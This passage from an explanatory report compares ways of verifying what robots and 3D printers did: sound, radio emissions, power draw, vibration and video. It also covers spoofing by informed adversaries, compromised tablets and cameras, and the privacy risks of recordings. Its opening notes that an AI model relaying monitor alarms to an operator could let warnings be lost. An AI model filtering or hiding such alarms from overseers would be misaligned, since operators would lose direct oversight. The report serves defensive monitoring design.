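The monitor therefore needs its own way to reach a person, such as a warning light or a separate connection. It should also send a regular signal that it is working, so that people don't assume all is well when it goes silent. If it keeps the original recording, a second person can check the result later on another computer.

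If an AI model runs the robot and summarises the monitor's alarms for the operator, warnings can also be lost, because the operator is again relying on the model's report. The model may use the alarms to correct its work, but the operator should receive them directly.

### How hard sound is to fake

In *Stealthy Cyber Anomaly Detection On Large Noisy Multi-material 3D Printer Datasets* (2022), Yoginath, Iannacone and colleagues describe side-channel emissions as "exceptionally difficult to spoof". They offer this as background to their work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and do not test it. Their experiments measured electric current in a 3D printer, not sound.

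There is a good physical reason for the claim, since a motor that turns under load makes noise whatever text the software writes to its log. But the claim is about the sound itself, and an attacker only has to get past a particular monitor. Yoginath and colleagues themselves warn that most side-channel research has used fairly coarse tampering, which casts doubt on how well the methods would work against a sophisticated attacker who prioritized stealth.

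The claim is strongest for a robot whose controller has no loudspeaker, no network path to the monitor and no access to the microphone or the stored recordings. An attacker who took over the controller could then influence the recording only by moving the robot. Someone physically in the room could still interfere.

It is much weaker for the arrangement that Erdogan and colleagues suggest, in which a floor manager leaves "a work tablet" near the robot to listen. A work tablet normally has a network connection, a loudspeaker, other apps and several users. It may be on the same network as the robot, and staff may even use it to send the robot instructions. Erdogan and colleagues do not specify how the attacker got into the robot's software. If the attacker used the workplace network, the tablet might be compromised too.

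A cheap recorder with no network connection would remove most of this risk. Somebody would have to collect its recordings by hand, so it would suit an audit at the end of a shift better than an immediate alarm. For immediate alarms, a dedicated device that can send messages but not receive them would be a reasonable compromise.

#### Tests against an informed opponent

No published robot study, including *WaveVerif*, appears to have tested an acoustic check against an adaptive adversary.

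A protection can fail once an opponent knows about it. In *Hiding My Real Self!* (2022), Liang, Zonouz and Beyah trained a neural network to follow a 3D printer's head on video, which would let a thief copy the design. They then tried to protect the design by projecting patterns of light onto the printing area. The existing patterns they tried all defeated a thief who did not know about the projector, but none defeated a thief who had included images with the projected light in the network's training data. One of the researchers' three new patterns did protect the design against the informed thief.

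In that study the informed party was an eavesdropper, whereas in a check on a robot it would be the party trying to hide what the robot had done, so the results can't be converted into a success rate for either side. They do show that a protection can work perfectly against an unaware opponent and fail completely against an informed one. In research on sound, Wang and colleagues found that few of the proposed protections against eavesdropping had been tested at all.

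### Power, radio, vibration and video

An opponent who can imitate a robot's sound may not be able to imitate its power draw at the same time. A second signal could also reduce false alarms. Erdogan and colleagues recommend combining sound with other sensors but did not try it. *Reconstructing Robot Operations via Radio-Frequency Side-Channel* (Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja, 2022) offers the closest comparison with sound, because its experiments used the same model of robot arm and the same seven classes of movement.

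| Signal | Test | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Naming a robot arm's movement | 75% in 2022, 80–85% in 2025 | Phone within 1 m |
| Radio emissions | Naming a robot arm's movement | 96% in the baseline test, 77–96% in the others | Small antenna near the arm's base, and a receiver |
| Mains current | Detecting sabotaged 3D prints | 95% detected, 4% false alarms | Clamp around one wire of the power supply |
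| Vibration | Identifying 3D-printed objects | 46%, against 25% for guessing | Sensor attached to the machine |
| Video | Following a 3D printer's head | Path recovered for arbitrary prints | Camera with a clear view |

These percentages can't be used to rank the signals, because naming a movement, detecting sabotage and identifying an object are different tasks. Only the first two rows are directly comparable.

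#### Radio emissions

Motors and microprocessors give off weak radio waves when they run. In the radio study, Shah and colleagues placed an antenna about 11 cm long near the base of the uArm and trained a support vector machine on the signals. They had about 7,800 movement recordings, far fewer than in their sound study.

The paper's headline figure of "at least 96% accuracy" applies to the shortest and slowest movements, and to movements of 25 and 50 mm. Accuracy was lower at 2 mm (91%), 5 mm (78%) and 10 mm (89%). The text describes the 5 mm results as better than the baseline, which contradicts the table. Speed had a clearer effect, with accuracy falling from 96% at 12.5 mm a second to 77% at 100 mm a second. If the recordings were spread evenly over the movements and settings, each figure for a single movement is based on only about 22 test samples.

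The program found whole tasks easier, correctly identifying 100%, 88% and 88% of them in three sets of recordings. The errors were on packing tasks, only 57% of which it identified correctly in two of the sets.

Shah and colleagues could not measure any difference in this arm's radio signal between the suction pump being on and off, or between light and heavy packages. Its sound has the same limitation. If radio and sound agreed, that would be stronger evidence that the arm moved, but it would add almost no evidence about whether the arm was carrying anything.

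The radio signal may also be less directly tied to movement. Shah and colleagues think most of it came from the microprocessor in the arm's base, not the motors, so a match could partly reflect what the electronics were doing. If a gear stripped, the processor might emit much the same signal even though the arm had stopped following its commands.

They suggest using radio recordings of correct work in audits, so that a gradual change would stand out, but leave this for future research.

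#### Power draw

Rott and Salinas Monroy clamped a sensor around one wire between a 3D printer and the wall socket. A neural network predicted the current for each instruction in the G-code, and a large difference from the measured current raised an alarm. They trained the network on ten correct prints of one object and tested it on 250 more prints of the same object:

| Type of print | Prints | Alarms |
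|---|---|---|
| Instructions added | 50 | 50 |
| Instructions removed | 50 | 50 |
| Two instructions swapped | 50 | 41 |
| Gap left inside the object | 50 | 49 |
| Correct print | 50 | 2 |

The published summary gives an accuracy of "up to 96%". In the table, 96% is the share of correct prints that passed without an alarm. The detection rate ranged from 82% to 100%, depending on the type of sabotage. Rott and Salinas Monroy describe changes in printing speed as a threat but report no results for them.

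Power measurements complement sound best in detecting a gap inside the object, because the acoustic fingerprint did not detect missing plastic. When the printer left the gap, the motor that feeds the plastic stopped, and the total current changed enough to raise an alarm in 49 of 50 prints.

The heater may explain why total current was more useful here than it was to the developers of NSYNC. It draws more current than the motors, and Rott and Salinas Monroy removed its peaks before they analysed the rest. They left vertical movements for later work, and the object had only 84 instructions, so the result may not carry over to longer prints.

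Sensors inside the machine can give more detail. Yoginath and colleagues recorded eight electrical signals from a printer, including the current to each motor, and could locate small changes to temperature and to a single vertical movement. But they had to reach the printer's internal wiring and solder one of the connections. Each print produced more than 100 million readings per signal.

A clamp like the one Rott and Salinas Monroy used could measure the power draw of a robot arm that plugs into the wall, although the reading would also include the arm's computer and any other equipment on the same cable. A mobile robot runs on a battery, so measuring its power draw would mean opening it up or trusting its own sensors.

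#### Combining two signals

A second signal can make alarms much more credible. Take the earlier illustration of 100,000 log entries, of which 100 are false, and a sound monitor that detects 90% of false entries and raises false alarms on 15% of true ones. Suppose that a power monitor detects 95% and raises false alarms on 4%, roughly the rates found for whole prints, and that the two make their errors independently. If an alarm requires both monitors to agree, then

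detection rate = 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

false alarm rate = 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.6%

The monitors would catch about 86 of the 100 false entries and raise about 600 false alarms, so one alarm in eight would be real. With sound alone, about one alarm in 170 would be real.

The two monitors' errors would not be fully independent, because both signals come from the same motors. If a belt slips, the motor still turns, hums and draws current while the arm is in the wrong place. Requiring both monitors to flag an entry before raising an alarm also helps an opponent, who then needs to spoof only one of them. An owner who fears sabotage more than false alarms could investigate whenever either monitor flags an entry, but would then get false alarms on about 18% of true entries.

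#### Vibration and video

Vibration sensors pick up less room noise than microphones, and *Side-Channel Attacks Survive Noise Cancellation in 3D Printers* cites earlier work in which vibration alone gave a good estimate of what a printer was doing. However, a vibration sensor has to touch the machine, and on a moving arm it may need a cable or a battery.

Of these signals, only video can readily show whether the cup is on the shelf. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the final camera images were usually enough to expose a false claim of success. A camera is therefore better than any recording of motor noise for checking a claim that a task is complete, although it needs light and a clear view.

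The camera also has to be separate from the robot. Liang and colleagues point out that attackers may take over internet-connected surveillance cameras, and that some 3D printers have built-in cameras with weak access control. A camera that supplies images to the controlling model is convenient for the operator, but an intruder in the robot's software might be able to alter those images.

### What the recordings reveal

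These signals all first attracted attention because they leak information. If a recording is good enough to confirm what a robot did, someone else could use it to find out the same thing. In Shah and colleagues' warehouse example, a thief would want much the same recording as the warehouse's own auditor, since it could reveal how the business organises its work and whether its claims about efficiency are true.

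The risk is more serious in a hospital. Shah warns that someone could combine a record of a surgical robot's movements with the times patients arrived and left to work out who had which operation. A microphone in a home or an operating theatre would also record conversations.

Thieves do not need special equipment either. *A Non-Line-of-Sight, Multi-Modality-based Side-Channel IP Theft Attack on Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes an attack that uses two smartphones without a direct view of the printer. The researchers also tried it on a different printer in a new setting. They recommend soundproof enclosures and conductive ones that block magnetic signals. They did not show that the attack works when nearby printers are as loud as the target.

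If the monitor's microphone is inside such an enclosure, the owner has to protect the recordings instead of the sound. Ghazi Asgar and Reddy make a similar point about the cameras in many 3D printers, which help detect failed prints but become a privacy risk if someone hacks them.

The most private monitor would analyse the sound immediately, keep only the verdict and delete the recording. But then nobody could check a disputed verdict or test an improved classifier on recordings of old jobs. Removing the higher frequencies would make speech harder to understand, but in *WaveVerif* it also made combined movements much harder to recognise. A hospital that wants evidence for later disputes will probably have to keep full recordings for a time. It could encrypt them, limit who can open them and set a date for deleting them. The encryption key should be kept off the robot's computer, because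 an intruder who broke into the controller could otherwise use it to read or replace the evidence.
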